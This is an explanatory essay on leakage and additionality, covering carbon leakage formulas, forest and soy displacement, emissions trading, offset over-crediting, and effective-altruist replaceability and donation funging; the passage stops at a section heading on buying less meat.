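# Leakage and displacement: when an intervention moves a harm instead of reducing it

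## What is leakage, and how is it calculated?

When an intervention increases a harm outside its reach, that increase is called leakage. The word comes from climate and forest policy, where economists have a formula for it and have argued about its size since the 1990s. In farm policy it is usually called slippage. The same worry arises well beyond these fields. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and working lives, face it when they ask whether boycotting a product or refusing a job changes anything. Governments face it when they consider whether strict rules on artificial intelligence would mostly move its development abroad.

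Leakage is the harm an intervention adds elsewhere, and the leakage rate is that harm divided by the harm prevented where the intervention applies. For example, when a government closes a forest to logging, builders and sawmills still want as much timber as before, so the price rises and the owners of other forests cut more. If the closure keeps 100 tonnes of carbon in trees that loggers would have felled, and the extra cutting elsewhere releases 40 tonnes, the leakage rate is 40 percent. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage between countries by the same ratio. At 100 percent the closure does not reduce total emissions, and above 100 percent it increases them.

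Both of those tonnages depend on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the intervention, which nobody can observe. A benefit is additional if it would not have occurred without the intervention. If the closed forest stands on slopes too steep to log at a profit, its trees were safe anyway, and the carbon in them is not additional. Developers who want to sell carbon credits under the Paris Agreement must demonstrate additionality. UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, a UN climate convention standard that took effect in May 2026, requires them to show that no law already mandates the project and, as a rule, that it would not be profitable without the income from credits. The counterfactual also matters outside the forest. Logging in the next valley might have risen anyway because of a housing boom, and only the part of the increase that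 the closure caused is leakage.

It is easy to run additionality and leakage together, and specialists sometimes do. Filewod and McCarney (2023), in *Avoiding leakage from nature-based offsets by design*, write at one point that leakage "by definition reduces the additionality of a project". Keeping them apart makes the arithmetic easier. A benefit that would have come anyway earns the intervention no credit at all. A benefit that leaked was real, and a response somewhere else then undid it. So the two deductions multiply:

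net effect = claimed effect × additional share × (1 − leakage rate)

Suppose a project claims 1,000 tonnes, 60 percent of them are additional, and the leakage rate is 40 percent. The closure saved 600 tonnes, but 240 of those reappear elsewhere, which leaves 360. Omitting either deduction gives 600. Subtracting both from the original claim (1,000 − 400 − 400 = 200) deducts too much, because the 400 tonnes that were safe anyway took no timber off the market and so could not displace any logging.

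However, additionality and leakage are linked. Filewod and McCarney point out that if a project is additional because it takes timber off a market, some leakage is almost certain to follow. A very low leakage figure for such a project is therefore suspicious, because it may mean the project changed nothing. They suspect this of programmes that pay farmers to take land out of production, since farmers tend to enrol their worst fields, some of which they would have stopped using anyway.

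### How the harm moves

The most direct form of leakage is activity shifting, in which people affected by a restriction continue the same activity elsewhere. For example, a logging crew that loses access to one valley moves to the next. *It's time to fix the biodiversity leak*, by Balmford, Ball and colleagues, describes the same behavior among farmers, hunters and fishers around conservation projects. The people running a project can at least watch for activity shifting, because they know who used to work the land.

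Market leakage happens through prices, without anyone having to move. The closure makes timber scarcer, the price rises, and owners who have never heard of the closure cut more, possibly on another continent. It is very hard to separate this extra cutting from what they would have cut anyway, because an outsider can't see why any particular owner decided to cut.

Over a longer period, factories can move as well as sales. If one country charges its steelmakers for their emissions, foreign rivals gain customers, and the next steel plant might be built abroad. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a review of 64 studies, treat this relocated investment as the long-run form of lost competitiveness. But if the new plant is cleaner than the old one, jobs may move abroad without an equal amount of emissions. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*,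 a brief from the US research institute Resources for the Future, therefore separates carbon leakage from the leakage of production or investment. Treating the two as the same is politically useful because it gives an environmental justification to measures that protect domestic industry.

When a region burns less oil and coal, the world price of both falls, so buyers elsewhere burn more. Producers who expect strict policy may also extract faster before it arrives, an effect economists call the green paradox, which moves emissions earlier in time.

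The simplest case of complete leakage occurs under a fixed overall cap. In an emissions trading system, a government issues a set number of permits and firms trade them. Suppose one member country shuts a coal plant early. The owner no longer needs the plant's permits, so their price falls and a firm in another country uses them. Total emissions still equal the cap. In *Overlapping Climate Policies*, Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2021) call this the waterbed effect and put it at 100 percent for a fixed cap, such as the one the European Union had before its 2018 reform. A plain carbon tax sets no cap, so the effect is zero. Most real systems lie in between because they have price floors or rules that cancel surplus permits.

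Perino and colleagues count the waterbed separately from ordinary displacement and multiply the two:

net effect = local cut × (1 − L) × (1 − W)

Here L is the share of the cut that shifts to other places inside the system while the permit price stays the same (through more imported electricity, for example), and W is the share of the remaining cut that the cap allows to be emitted anyway, known as the waterbed effect. If half of a 100-tonne cut shifts to imports and the waterbed effect cancels 40 percent of the rest, total emissions fall by 30 tonnes. When W is 100 percent, no local policy can change total emissions. Loosening the cap so that W falls below 100 percent allows policies with L below 100 percent to reduce total emissions, but it also allows policies with L above 100 percent to increase them.

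Some leakage has little to do with any of these markets. UNFCCC's *Addressing leakage in mechanism methodologies* (2025), the leakage standard for Paris Agreement credits, covers cases where a project replaces a fossil-fuel boiler and another site reuses the old one, or where a project buys up biomass and its previous users go back to fossil fuel.

Leakage can also be negative, which means that an intervention reduces the harm outside its reach. Carbon prices push firms towards cleaner methods, and firms in countries without a carbon price may copy those methods. Perino and colleagues also derive negative leakage for policies that reduce demand for dirty production, such as support for renewable energy or efficiency, because a country that needs less coal power also imports less of it. The UN standard uses the opposite signs, so "negative leakage" means higher emissions outside the project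 and "positive leakage" means lower ones. The standard also deliberately treats the two differently, since developers must subtract a net increase elsewhere but get no credit for a net decrease.

### Calculating the rate for a closed forest

The best-known formula comes from *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs* (Murray, McCarl and Lee, 2004). It covers only market leakage and uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price rises by one percent. If the price of timber rises by one percent, a supply elasticity of 1 means that producers supply one percent more, and a demand elasticity of −1 means that buyers want one percent less.

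Suppose the government is about to close a forest that sells 100 loads of timber a year, and the forests that stay open sell 1,000. After the closure, buyers still want 1,100 loads at the old price, but only 1,000 are for sale. The price has to rise until the open forests cut enough extra timber and buyers reduce their purchases enough to close the gap of 100 loads. If the elasticity of supply is 1 and the elasticity of demand is −1, each one percent increase in price adds 10 loads of supply (one percent of 1,000) and removes 11 loads of demand (one percent of 1,100). That closes 21 loads of the gap, so the price must rise by about 4.8 percent. The open forests end up cutting about 48 extra loads, and buyers go without the other 52.

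So the share of the lost timber that comes back as logging elsewhere depends on how strongly outside suppliers respond compared with suppliers and buyers together. To get from timber to harm, multiply by the harm per load outside relative to the harm per load inside. That gives the formula:

L = 100 × e × C_N / ([e − E(1 + φ)] × C_R)

L is the leakage rate in percent, e is the supply elasticity, and E is the demand elasticity, which is negative. φ is the size of the restricted supply relative to the rest, here 100/1,000 = 0.1. C_N and C_R are the harm per unit outside and inside the restriction. For a forest, C_N is the carbon lost per load cut, and C_R is the carbon saved per load left standing. With e = 1, E = −1, φ = 0.1 and equal harm per unit, L = 100/2.1, or 47.6 percent. Murray and colleagues give 47 percent.

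If buyers respond less to price, with E = −0.2 and everything else unchanged, each 1 percent rise in price reduces demand by only 2.2 loads. The price then has to rise by about 8 percent to close the gap, and the open forests supply 82 of the missing 100 loads, so leakage is 82 percent. If E is −1 again and each load cut outside does twice the harm of a load cut inside, the same 48 loads move, but they now cancel about 95 percent of the benefit. With both changes, the rate is 164 percent, and the closure does more harm than good.

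Balmford and colleagues compared two hypothetical projects, each of which turns 1,000 square kilometres of farmland back into natural habitat. They assumed that other farms would replace all of the lost crop. On Brazilian soy land, the gain for wildlife probably exceeds the losses elsewhere, because most of the replacement soy would grow in countries with less biodiversity. If the project were on British arable land, Britain would import the missing wheat, barley and rapeseed, largely from countries with more species to lose, and the damage there would probably far exceed the gain at home. The same share of production moves in both cases, so whether each project is worth doing depends on the difference in harm per unit between the old and new locations.

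### Why being small does not help

A small project barely moves the price, so it leaks little in absolute terms, but it loses a larger proportion of its savings to leakage than a large project does. With unit elasticities and equal harm per unit, closing half the market (φ = 1) gives 33 percent leakage, closing an eleventh of it (φ = 0.1) gives 47.6 percent, and closing a very small share gives almost 50 percent. As the derivation above shows, all buyers face the higher price, but only suppliers whose forests remain open can respond to it by cutting more. The more forest a government closes, the fewer suppliers are left to fill the gap. A tiny project leaves nearly all of them in business, and although each cuts only slightly more, the total is large relative to the project's small saving.

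Murray and colleagues use this to answer an argument about small timber-exporting countries. If a country has about 1 percent of the world market, and the world elasticities of supply and demand are 1 and −1, then demand for that country's timber has an elasticity of around −200, because buyers can easily go elsewhere. With −200, the formula gives leakage of about half a percent, which is a fair estimate for leakage inside the country. It leaves out leakage to the rest of the world, where other suppliers can replace the missing timber, which is why the demand was so elastic. With the world elasticities, the rate is just under 50 percent.

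I would not lean too hard on size alone, however, and neither do the newer models.

Daigneault and colleagues (2025) simulated forests and timber markets over time in *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry*. In their model, a new project leaks more where many similar projects already exist, according to *Forest Carbon Projects May Help More Than We Thought*, a summary by The Nature Conservancy, the conservation group that led the study. The simple formula does not predict that a new project's leakage can rise with the total size of the programme.

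### What the formula leaves out

The derivation assumes a single market. If builders who can't get timber switch to steel and cement, the emissions from those materials are also leakage, but the formula doesn't include them. The formula also doesn't work for a forest that farmers would have cleared for crops. Demand for farmland drives that clearing, so timber elasticities are the wrong ones to use.

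The formula also assumes that timber from one forest is as good as timber from another. Murray and colleagues relax this assumption with a substitution factor γ, which runs from 0 (no substitution) to 1 (perfect substitutes) and multiplies both the numerator and the φ in the denominator. At γ = 0.5, leakage in the main example falls from 47.6 percent to about 24 percent. But rarity is an unreliable reason to assume low leakage. Few other species are close substitutes for mahogany, but a buyer who can't get it from one site in Bolivia can look for it at another, or in Brazil. The lack of substitutes also makes mahogany buyers more willing to accept higher prices, which raises leakage.

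The formula also describes a single point in time, but forests change. Higher timber prices can lead owners to plant more trees or take better care of them, so that displaced logging overstates displaced carbon. Daigneault and colleagues conclude that harvest figures are a poor proxy for carbon leakage, and that some project designs have negative carbon leakage. Murray and colleagues had earlier found one such case in their simulations, at −4.4 percent, but advised against giving it much weight.

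The biggest practical difficulty is finding values for the elasticities. For US federal logging restrictions in the Pacific Northwest, the formula gives 87 percent, close to the 84 percent from a statistical model of the lumber market, but the elasticities came from that same model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Filewod and McCarney applied the formula to a forest conservation project in British Columbia and got about 69 percent, while the project had deducted about 11 percent from its recent credits for leakage. Varying the elasticities by a quarter gave results from 58 to 78 percent, but published estimates for individual regions span two orders of magnitude. If the ratio of supply elasticity to demand elasticity (ignoring the minus sign) could be anything from 0.1 to 10, the leakage rate of a small project could range from 9 to 91 percent.

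## How much of the harm moves in practice?

Researchers estimate leakage by simulating a policy in an economic model or by studying what happened after a real one. For carbon pricing, models usually predict moderate leakage, but most studies of actual trade in goods have not found any.

### Carbon pricing

Chen and colleagues compared leakage rates from 25 modelling studies of emissions trading. On average, the studies estimate that 27 percent of the emissions cut under a scheme would reappear outside it. But the estimates range from −8 to 90 percent, and Chen and colleagues warn against applying the average to any particular scheme. Some of the spread comes from the choice of model. Models of a whole economy give rates about 17 percentage points lower than the others, many of which cover only the energy sector or a single heavy industry.

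The level of the carbon price explains almost none of the spread in leakage rates. This rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. A higher price can push more production abroad, but it also causes larger cuts at home, so the rate can stay the same.

Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three studies of trade under real carbon-pricing schemes and found no significant effect, although the usual worry is that customers will switch to foreign steel or cement. Investment did move. In China, firms covered by regional pilot schemes set up more subsidiaries in other regions and abroad within about three years, although the average carbon price was only about $5 per tonne. Economists had expected relocation to take much longer. This evidence doesn't give a leakage rate, because nobody can convert a count of new subsidiaries into tonnes of carbon without knowing what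 they make and how.

Evidence is mixed on companies with plants both inside and outside an emissions trading scheme. Some Chinese firms shifted emissions to sister companies outside the pilot schemes. Multinationals in the EU scheme showed no such pattern, and companies in the Tokyo and Saitama schemes also cut emissions at their unregulated sites, an effect called negative leakage.

Electricity crosses state borders easily in the United States. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative prices power-plant emissions in a group of northeastern states, and California has its own scheme. Utilities can respond by buying power from neighboring states outside the schemes. Across four studies, the overall increase in generation outside the schemes is too uncertain to be statistically significant, but the increase at coal plants is small and statistically significant. Around the northeastern scheme,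 much of the replacement power came from gas. If a gas plant outside the scheme replaces a coal plant inside it and emits half as much carbon per unit of power, leakage is 50 percent even though all of the generation moved.

One modelling study in the review gives a leakage rate of 45 percent for California. Another gives 42 percent for the power sector, but notes that US coal exports and world gas production rose as American plants switched from coal to gas. Counting those increases could push total leakage above 100 percent.

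In contrast to the null result for goods trade, Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025) found leakage through imports in the OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, which used data on 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median rate is about 3 percent and the mean is 14 percent. A few industries with very high rates can raise the mean this far above the median. For example, if five industries have leakage rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 60 percent, the median is 3 and the mean is 14. In the OECD data, rates are high in small open economies and in high-emission sectors such as basic metals, so neither average is a good guide for a small country deciding how to regulate its steelworks.

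Leakage also depends on the type of policy. Carbon taxes and emissions trading increased both the volume of imports and the carbon emitted per unit of imports, whereas support for clean technology tended to lower the carbon emitted per unit. Another OECD working paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, gives a rough estimate of 13 percent for leakage through trade for cement and steel plants.

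Leakage rates can be much higher for a country acting alone inside a larger system. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) models an economy-wide carbon tax in Denmark and estimates a leakage rate of about 70 percent. The main cause is EU climate policy, presumably through the waterbed effect.

### Why models and observation disagree

Most of the trade studies cover the first three phases of the EU's emissions trading system, which ran from 2005 to 2020. During that time the EU gave many free permits to the industries most likely to lose business to foreign competitors. Firms in those industries therefore paid little for their emissions, and the studies can't show what would happen if they paid the full price. Recessions and swings in demand also affected trade more than the carbon price did, which makes a small effect of the price hard to detect.

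Studies that compare firms also miss effects on the whole economy, such as a fall in world fuel prices. Comparing a regulated German steelmaker with an unregulated one won't show whether lower prices led to more coal being burned in Asia, however good the data are.

Many of the models assume that capital can't move between countries, so they leave out relocated investment, the effect that shows up most clearly in the observational studies. Their results also depend heavily on trade elasticities estimated from past data. The 27 percent average could therefore be too high or too low. The lack of visible trade leakage under free permits is also only weak evidence that exposed industries would stay where they are without those permits.

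### Forests and farmland

Leakage estimates for forests are often higher. When the US government protected old-growth forests in the Pacific Northwest, the annual harvest there fell by about 2.1 billion board-feet (a board-foot is a piece of wood one foot square and one inch thick). Balmford and colleagues cite an estimate that loggers elsewhere in North America cut 1.7 billion more in response, replacing about 81 percent of the lost timber. The share of the ecological damage that moved is harder to know. If much of the replacement came from plantations, the loss of wildlife was smaller than the timber figure suggests, though Balmford and colleagues think it was probably still substantial.

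Under the Amazon soy moratorium, large trading companies agreed not to buy soybeans grown on newly cleared land. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022) simulated its effects from 2011 to 2016 in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*. In their model, the moratorium prevented 409,000 hectares of clearing in the Brazilian Amazon. Extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil offset 53 percent of that, and clearing abroad offset just over 3 percent, so the net reduction worldwide was about 180,000 hectares.

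Leakage within Brazil was high because the moratorium left farmers plenty of forest to clear. The model assumes that participating traders can stop clearing for soy in municipalities where they have at least 75 percent of the market, and only 10 percent of the country's forest lay in such municipalities.

Some production did leave Brazil, despite the low figure for other countries. China buys most of the world's soy exports, and Brazil and the United States compete to supply it. When Brazil grew less in the simulation, American farmers grew more, mostly on existing farmland. Bolivia and Paraguay have more forest to lose, but they sell mainly to Europe, so the change affected them little. The American expansion may still have damaged prairies and wetlands, which the forest figures leave out. Villoria and colleagues also caution against assuming the same for palm oil. Oil palms grow in the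 same climates as tropical rainforest, so replacement plantations are much more likely to destroy forest.

Knoke, Cueva and colleagues (2025) give a much larger estimate of leakage between countries. To estimate how much forest would have disappeared without conservation, *Global deforestation rates deviate from a profit-oriented baseline* simulated 28 countries in which landowners clear forest whenever farming it looks profitable, then compared the result with actual deforestation. The leakage estimate was added in the revised version, *Measuring the deforestation that did not happen*. Where some countries cleared less than the simulation predicted, others tended to clear more, and from these correlations the team infers that leakage offset 43 percent of the reductions.

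This estimate covers all crops and 87 percent of the world's deforestation, so it need not match the 3 percent for soy. But a correlation between countries is a weak basis for a leakage rate. In the first version, the same team suggested that some countries exceeded the simulated rate because of subsistence farming or election promises. That clearing would have happened whatever Brazil did, so counting it as leakage would make the rate too high.

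Local displacement is also difficult to prove. Balmford and colleagues describe an assessment of 423 protected areas in East Africa, where forest loss in the surrounding buffer zones often exceeded the regional average. The pattern was strongest around national parks that had slowed clearing inside their boundaries. Activity shifting would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the land around parks was simply attractive to farmers.

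For the British farmland project from the previous section, leakage probably exceeds 100 percent. About 40 percent of the damage abroad would occur in Australia, from growing oilseed rape. These estimates assume that imports would replace the entire lost harvest, in proportion to Britain's current imports. If buyers went without half of the lost harvest, the damage abroad would fall by half, and the project might reduce total damage. The comparison is best read as a warning about location, not as a measured leakage rate.

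### When there was little to leak

Some interventions achieve much less than promised because most of the benefit claimed for them would have happened anyway. Forest carbon offsets are the best-documented case. Under REDD+, a framework for paying to reduce deforestation, project developers can sell credits for forest that they say would have been lost without the project.

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 such projects. The evaluations compared each project with similar forest outside it. Deforestation was lower than in the comparison forest in 36 of the 44 projects, though the difference was statistically significant in only 12. So most projects probably did some good, but together they claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations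 support. The typical project overclaimed by a factor of 4.1. The combined figure is higher because it gives more weight to the projects that claimed the most.

The error came largely from the baselines. Developers predicted what would have happened without a project by picking a reference area and projecting its deforestation forward. The reference areas tended to be easier to reach and less forested than the project areas. One project in Peru used a reference area with an average inaccessibility of 13.8 hours, compared with 25.5 hours for the project. Forests near roads and towns disappear faster, so the baseline made remote forest look more threatened than it was. Unrealistic models of future clearing added to the error.

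Swinfield and colleagues found that global satellite maps showed more deforestation inside the project areas than the projects' own maps did. The median loss was 0.26 percent of forest per year in the global maps and 0.17 percent in the projects' own figures. This contradicts critics of the independent evaluations, who had argued that global maps miss deforestation that the projects' own maps pick up.

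For these projects, additionality was a far bigger problem than leakage. A ratio of 10.7 means that only about 9 percent of the claimed savings were additional, or about 93 of every 1,000 tonnes claimed. A leakage rate of 40 percent reduces those 93 tonnes to about 56. Eliminating leakage would recover about 37 tonnes, while an accurate baseline would have kept the other 907 from being claimed.

Leakage can't explain the discrepancy either. If a project drives loggers into the forest that evaluators use for comparison, that forest loses more trees and the project looks better than it is. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* therefore points out that displacement is more likely to raise the independent estimates than to lower them.

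California's forest offset program had a milder version of the baseline problem. It credits landowners whose forests hold more carbon than a regional benchmark. According to *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, many of those benchmarks were too low for the forest types involved, and about 29 percent of the credits analyzed were excess.

A company can also keep its pledge without changing anything. By 2018, many palm-oil companies in Indonesia were carrying out pledges to stop deforestation on plantations they owned or bought from. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) compared plantations linked to these pledges with other plantations. Where a company with a pledge owned the mill, annual deforestation on the linked plantations fell from 7.10 percent in 2001–2012 to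 0.48 percent in 2018–2020. Where the mill's owner had made no pledge, it fell from 7.12 to 0.62 percent. The two declines differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is not statistically significant.

Stigler and colleagues attribute the shared decline to economic conditions and government policy, which made clearing forest less attractive for everyone. A company looking only at its own suppliers would have taken the decline as a sign that its pledge had worked. The researchers also compared plantations according to which refiners bought their oil, and again found no significant effect. That result is less reliable, because buyers changed suppliers often and the two groups had been following different trends before the pledges.

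### What lowers leakage

Leakage tends to be lower when climate policies cover more of the world's emissions, because there are fewer places for emissions to move. In the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, each additional 10 percentage points of world emissions covered was associated with a leakage rate about 4.7 percentage points lower. Which countries join also matters. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28 to 3 percent when China joined the EU's efforts, because China is large and makes many energy-intensive goods. Including countries that export fossil fuels helps with a separate problem, which is that other buyers burn more fuel when the price falls.

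Brazilian soy follows the same pattern. Villoria and colleagues simulated a rule that every trader exporting to the EU must stop buying soy from newly cleared land. In the simulation, the rule raised the share of Brazil's forest under restriction from 10 to 15 percent and lowered domestic leakage from 53 to 43 percent. The result depends on traders applying the rule to everything they buy. They might instead send compliant soy to Europe and the rest to China. Europe has less power to prevent this than it used to, because its share of Brazil's soy exports fell from 18 percent in 2011 to 9 percent in 2017.

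A government that can't persuade others to join can use a border adjustment, which charges importers for the emissions from making their goods so that foreign producers gain no advantage from laxer rules. In the modelling studies, leakage rates were about 8 percentage points lower with border adjustments. By the same estimates, that is about the same difference as extending a scheme to another 16 percent of world emissions. Some leakage remains because a border adjustment addresses only competition in traded goods, not cheaper fossil fuel elsewhere.

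The EU's carbon border levy began with a transitional phase in October 2023, and the charge applies to imports from 2026. It covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Charging for steel but not for most products made from it gives manufacturers a reason to make those products abroad instead. On December 1, 2026, the Council of the EU and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 downstream goods from January 2028, according to The News International's *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee* (2026).

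The charge will eventually replace free permits for the industries it covers, so European producers will start to pay for emissions that used to be free. That will be a much better test of trade leakage than the years of free permits were. The scheme also faces political opposition. India and South Africa object to the EU imposing its own carbon price on their exports, and many critics see it as unfair to developing countries, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026).

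Conservation projects can't charge a fee at a border, and many of the people running them don't plan for leakage. In preliminary results from a survey of 100 managers of tropical conservation projects, cited by Balmford and colleagues, 37 percent said they were unaware of the concept. One remedy is to reduce demand along with supply. If a project restricts wood-cutting and also gives families more efficient stoves, they have less reason to collect wood somewhere else. Another is to grow more on the land still available for farming. The Gola Rainforest Project in Sierra Leone helps nearby farmers raise their yields of cocoa and staple crops, so that they need less new land. But higher yields also make farming more profitable, which may encourage farmers to expand.

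Choosing the right site avoids some of these difficulties. Balmford and colleagues suggest restoring land that produces little, such as mangrove swamps that shrimp or fish farmers cleared and later abandoned, because there is little production to move elsewhere. But nature is usually under most pressure where the land is good for farming or logging, and protecting only unproductive land would leave those places exposed. Choosing unproductive land also brings back the problem of additionality, so Balmford and colleagues recommend looking more closely at any project that reports almost no lost production.

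## Does an action count if someone else would have done it anyway?

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to decide how to help others the most. One of their early ideas about careers was replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing if you hadn't. The standard example is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. She seems to have saved 100 lives, but if she hadn't taken the post, the hospital would probably have hired another surgeon, who would have saved many of the same patients. Her true impact is only the lives that the other surgeon would not have saved.

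Refusing a harmful job can also cause leakage. If an engineer turns down a job at a company that pollutes a river and the company hires someone else, the replacement does the harm the engineer declined to do. If the replacement is more careless than the engineer would have been, the leakage rate exceeds 100 percent. Taking a good job can lack additionality for the same reason, since most of a surgeon's patients would have lived anyway if another surgeon had treated them.

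### How many jobs does one more worker add?

In 2014 the economist O'Keeffe-O'Donovan tried to quantify this for 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that had popularised the idea. His article, *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, uses ordinary supply and demand. When one more person looks for work in an occupation, pay there falls very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers leave for other occupations. The number of jobs in the occupation therefore rises by between zero and one, or by half a job if employers and workers respond equally strongly.

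If D is the size of the elasticity of demand for workers and S is the elasticity of supply, one more worker adds D/(S + D) of a job and displaces S/(S + D) of another worker. The second fraction is also the leakage rate for closing a very small forest, if the harm per load is the same everywhere. The two match because a worker who quits an occupation takes labour off the market, just as the closure takes off timber.

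If 1,000 extra applicants would lead to 500 extra jobs, each applicant adds half a job on average. One extra applicant usually changes no employer's plans, but occasionally one leads a firm to open another position.

The fraction varies a lot between occupations. Britain has a nearly fixed number of training places for doctors and barristers, so a student who takes one displaces another, much as a fixed emissions cap cancels a local cut. A qualified doctor works in something closer to an ordinary market, so her decision to leave medicine has more effect than her decision to apply. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan guesses that joining a bank or consultancy adds less than half a job, because people move easily between those industries and others. For charities he guesses between half a job and one, because people who badly want charity work don't leave when pay dips. He has to guess because economists have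 estimated very few of the elasticities for individual occupations.

Some employers don't seem to fit the model. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn points to firms such as the trading company Jane Street, which he says hire every qualified person they can find. If someone turns down such a firm, it ends up one person smaller than it would have been. A commenter under the essay replied that the firm must set its bar for "qualified" somehow, and will probably raise it as the field gets more crowded, which would bring the long-run effect closer to the supply-and-demand answer. I find this reply convincing for finance, where many firms compete for the same opportunities, but less so for a small charity that has been looking for the right person for a year.

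### The 2015 correction

In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours rejected two conclusions he had seen people draw from replaceability. Some took jobs they thought harmful, and others turned down jobs at charities they admired, reasoning in both cases that someone else would do the work anyway.

His main point is that the argument shows only that a person's impact is smaller than it looks, not that it is close to zero. If half of a large benefit or harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still large.

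Todd also gives reasons to expect a sizeable remainder. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is usually the employer's first choice, and since organisations often say that hiring is very hard, Todd infers that the next candidate is often a much worse fit. The candidate who loses out can also do something useful elsewhere, which counts too. But someone who does the job worse than the next candidate would have can have a negative impact, even in a job that does obvious good.

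The argument that someone else would do a harmful job anyway also faces a moral objection. Suppose a hitman is about to shoot someone, and you shoot the victim a moment earlier. The victim would have died anyway, so the leakage from not shooting is 100 percent, yet most people would say you did something terribly wrong. Under most moral theories that don't judge acts purely by their results, it matters who does the harm. Better estimates of leakage can't answer this objection, because it applies even when leakage is complete. It applies most clearly to people who inflict harm directly, and it is less clear how it applies to a bank's accountant, whose work contributes to the harm only through several intermediate steps. Even someone who cares only about results has to count other effects, such as damage to their own character and reputation, or the encouragement their example gives others.

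80,000 Hours had contributed to the confusion. In a comment under Kuhn's essay, Todd wrote that the organisation had never said a person's net direct impact in a harmful career was zero. He estimated that joining an ordinary job market adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs. But the 2015 correction concedes that 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested in its early days that direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this to partly defend potentially harmful jobs. Todd apologised, and worried that some people had been too quick to turn down valuable work, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

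He kept the distinction between apparent and true impact. He also still thought that replaceability gave some support to "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Few people give away 30 percent of their income, so the next person in the same job probably wouldn't have made those donations. But he now considered this argument fairly weak. His most practical suggestion is to ask a prospective employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

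### Donations and other funders

Donors can be replaceable too. If a charity's project would have found another backer, your gift frees that backer's money for something else, and your effect is whatever the freed money buys. The charity evaluator GiveWell calls this "funging", from "fungibility".

GiveWell's *The fungibility question* uses the example of a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell estimates a 65 percent chance that one of two large malaria funders would pay for the programme in Togo if GiveWell didn't, and a 20 percent chance in Sokoto, a state in Nigeria. It also estimates that money freed at one of those funders, the Global Fund, does about 14 percent as much good as the malaria programme.

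In Togo, a grant has a 35 percent chance of paying for treatment that nobody else would have funded, and a 65 percent chance of freeing money that does 14 percent as much good. On average, it achieves roughly 44 percent of what it appears to (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14), compared with 83 percent in Sokoto. GiveWell rates the programme at about 11 times the value of cash transfers in Togo and 30 times in Sokoto. The difference in funging alone would lower Sokoto's rating from 30 to only about 16, so other differences between the two places must account for the rest of the gap.

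GiveWell staff describe these probabilities as subjective guesses. They can occasionally check one by looking at what happened to projects that a particular funder didn't support. According to GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018), other funders paid for some of the mosquito-net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded. This is about as close as anyone gets to observing a counterfactual, although the projects a charity doesn't fund may differ from the ones it does.

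A gift can also draw in other people's money, which GiveWell calls leverage. In GiveWell's hypothetical example, a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money, so the charity's true impact is 750 lives, at about $6.67 each. Dividing $5,000 by all 1,000 lives gives $5 each, but leaves out the 250 lives the government would have saved. Counting the government's money as if the charity had spent it gives $10 each.

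Funging can happen even when every funder is trying to do the most good. GiveWell (2021) describes a donor who gives $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was about to fund in full. GiveWell then has $50 more for its next choice, malaria nets, so the donor has in effect paid for nets. She loses only the difference in value between the two programmes, which may be small.

Organisations that persuade people to donate have a similar problem when they report their results. They often publish the total given through them or on their advice, but some of those donors would have given anyway. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing our Latest Influenced-Giving Metrics* counts about half of its influenced donations ($6.4 million of at least $12.3 million) as money its recommended charities would not otherwise have received. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income,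 estimates that an average pledger gives $100,000 before retirement and credits itself with about $15,000 of that. The two fractions aren't comparable, because the second is also discounted for gifts made far in the future and gifts to less effective charities.

Organisations trying to measure the same thing can get different answers because their methods differ. In August 2026, Rethink Priorities' *Measuring Counterfactual Impact in Effective Giving* announced a comparison of 22 organisations in more than ten countries. Among organisations with roughly similar donor surveys, about 60 percent of the apparent difference in their estimates came from their methods rather than their donors. A charity that looks twice as good as another at raising additional money may therefore only have asked its donors a different question. The analysis, by the economist Samara Mendez, also casts doubt on the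 widespread belief that effective altruists would have made their donations without prompting.

Fundraisers have reason to care where the money comes from as well as how much they raise. The Center for Global Development contrasts a charity that beats three other qualified organisations to a $2 million government contract with one that persuades a rich donor to give $1 million instead of spending it on luxuries. The first charity raises twice as much, but most of that money would have gone to similar work anyway.

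### Buying less meat

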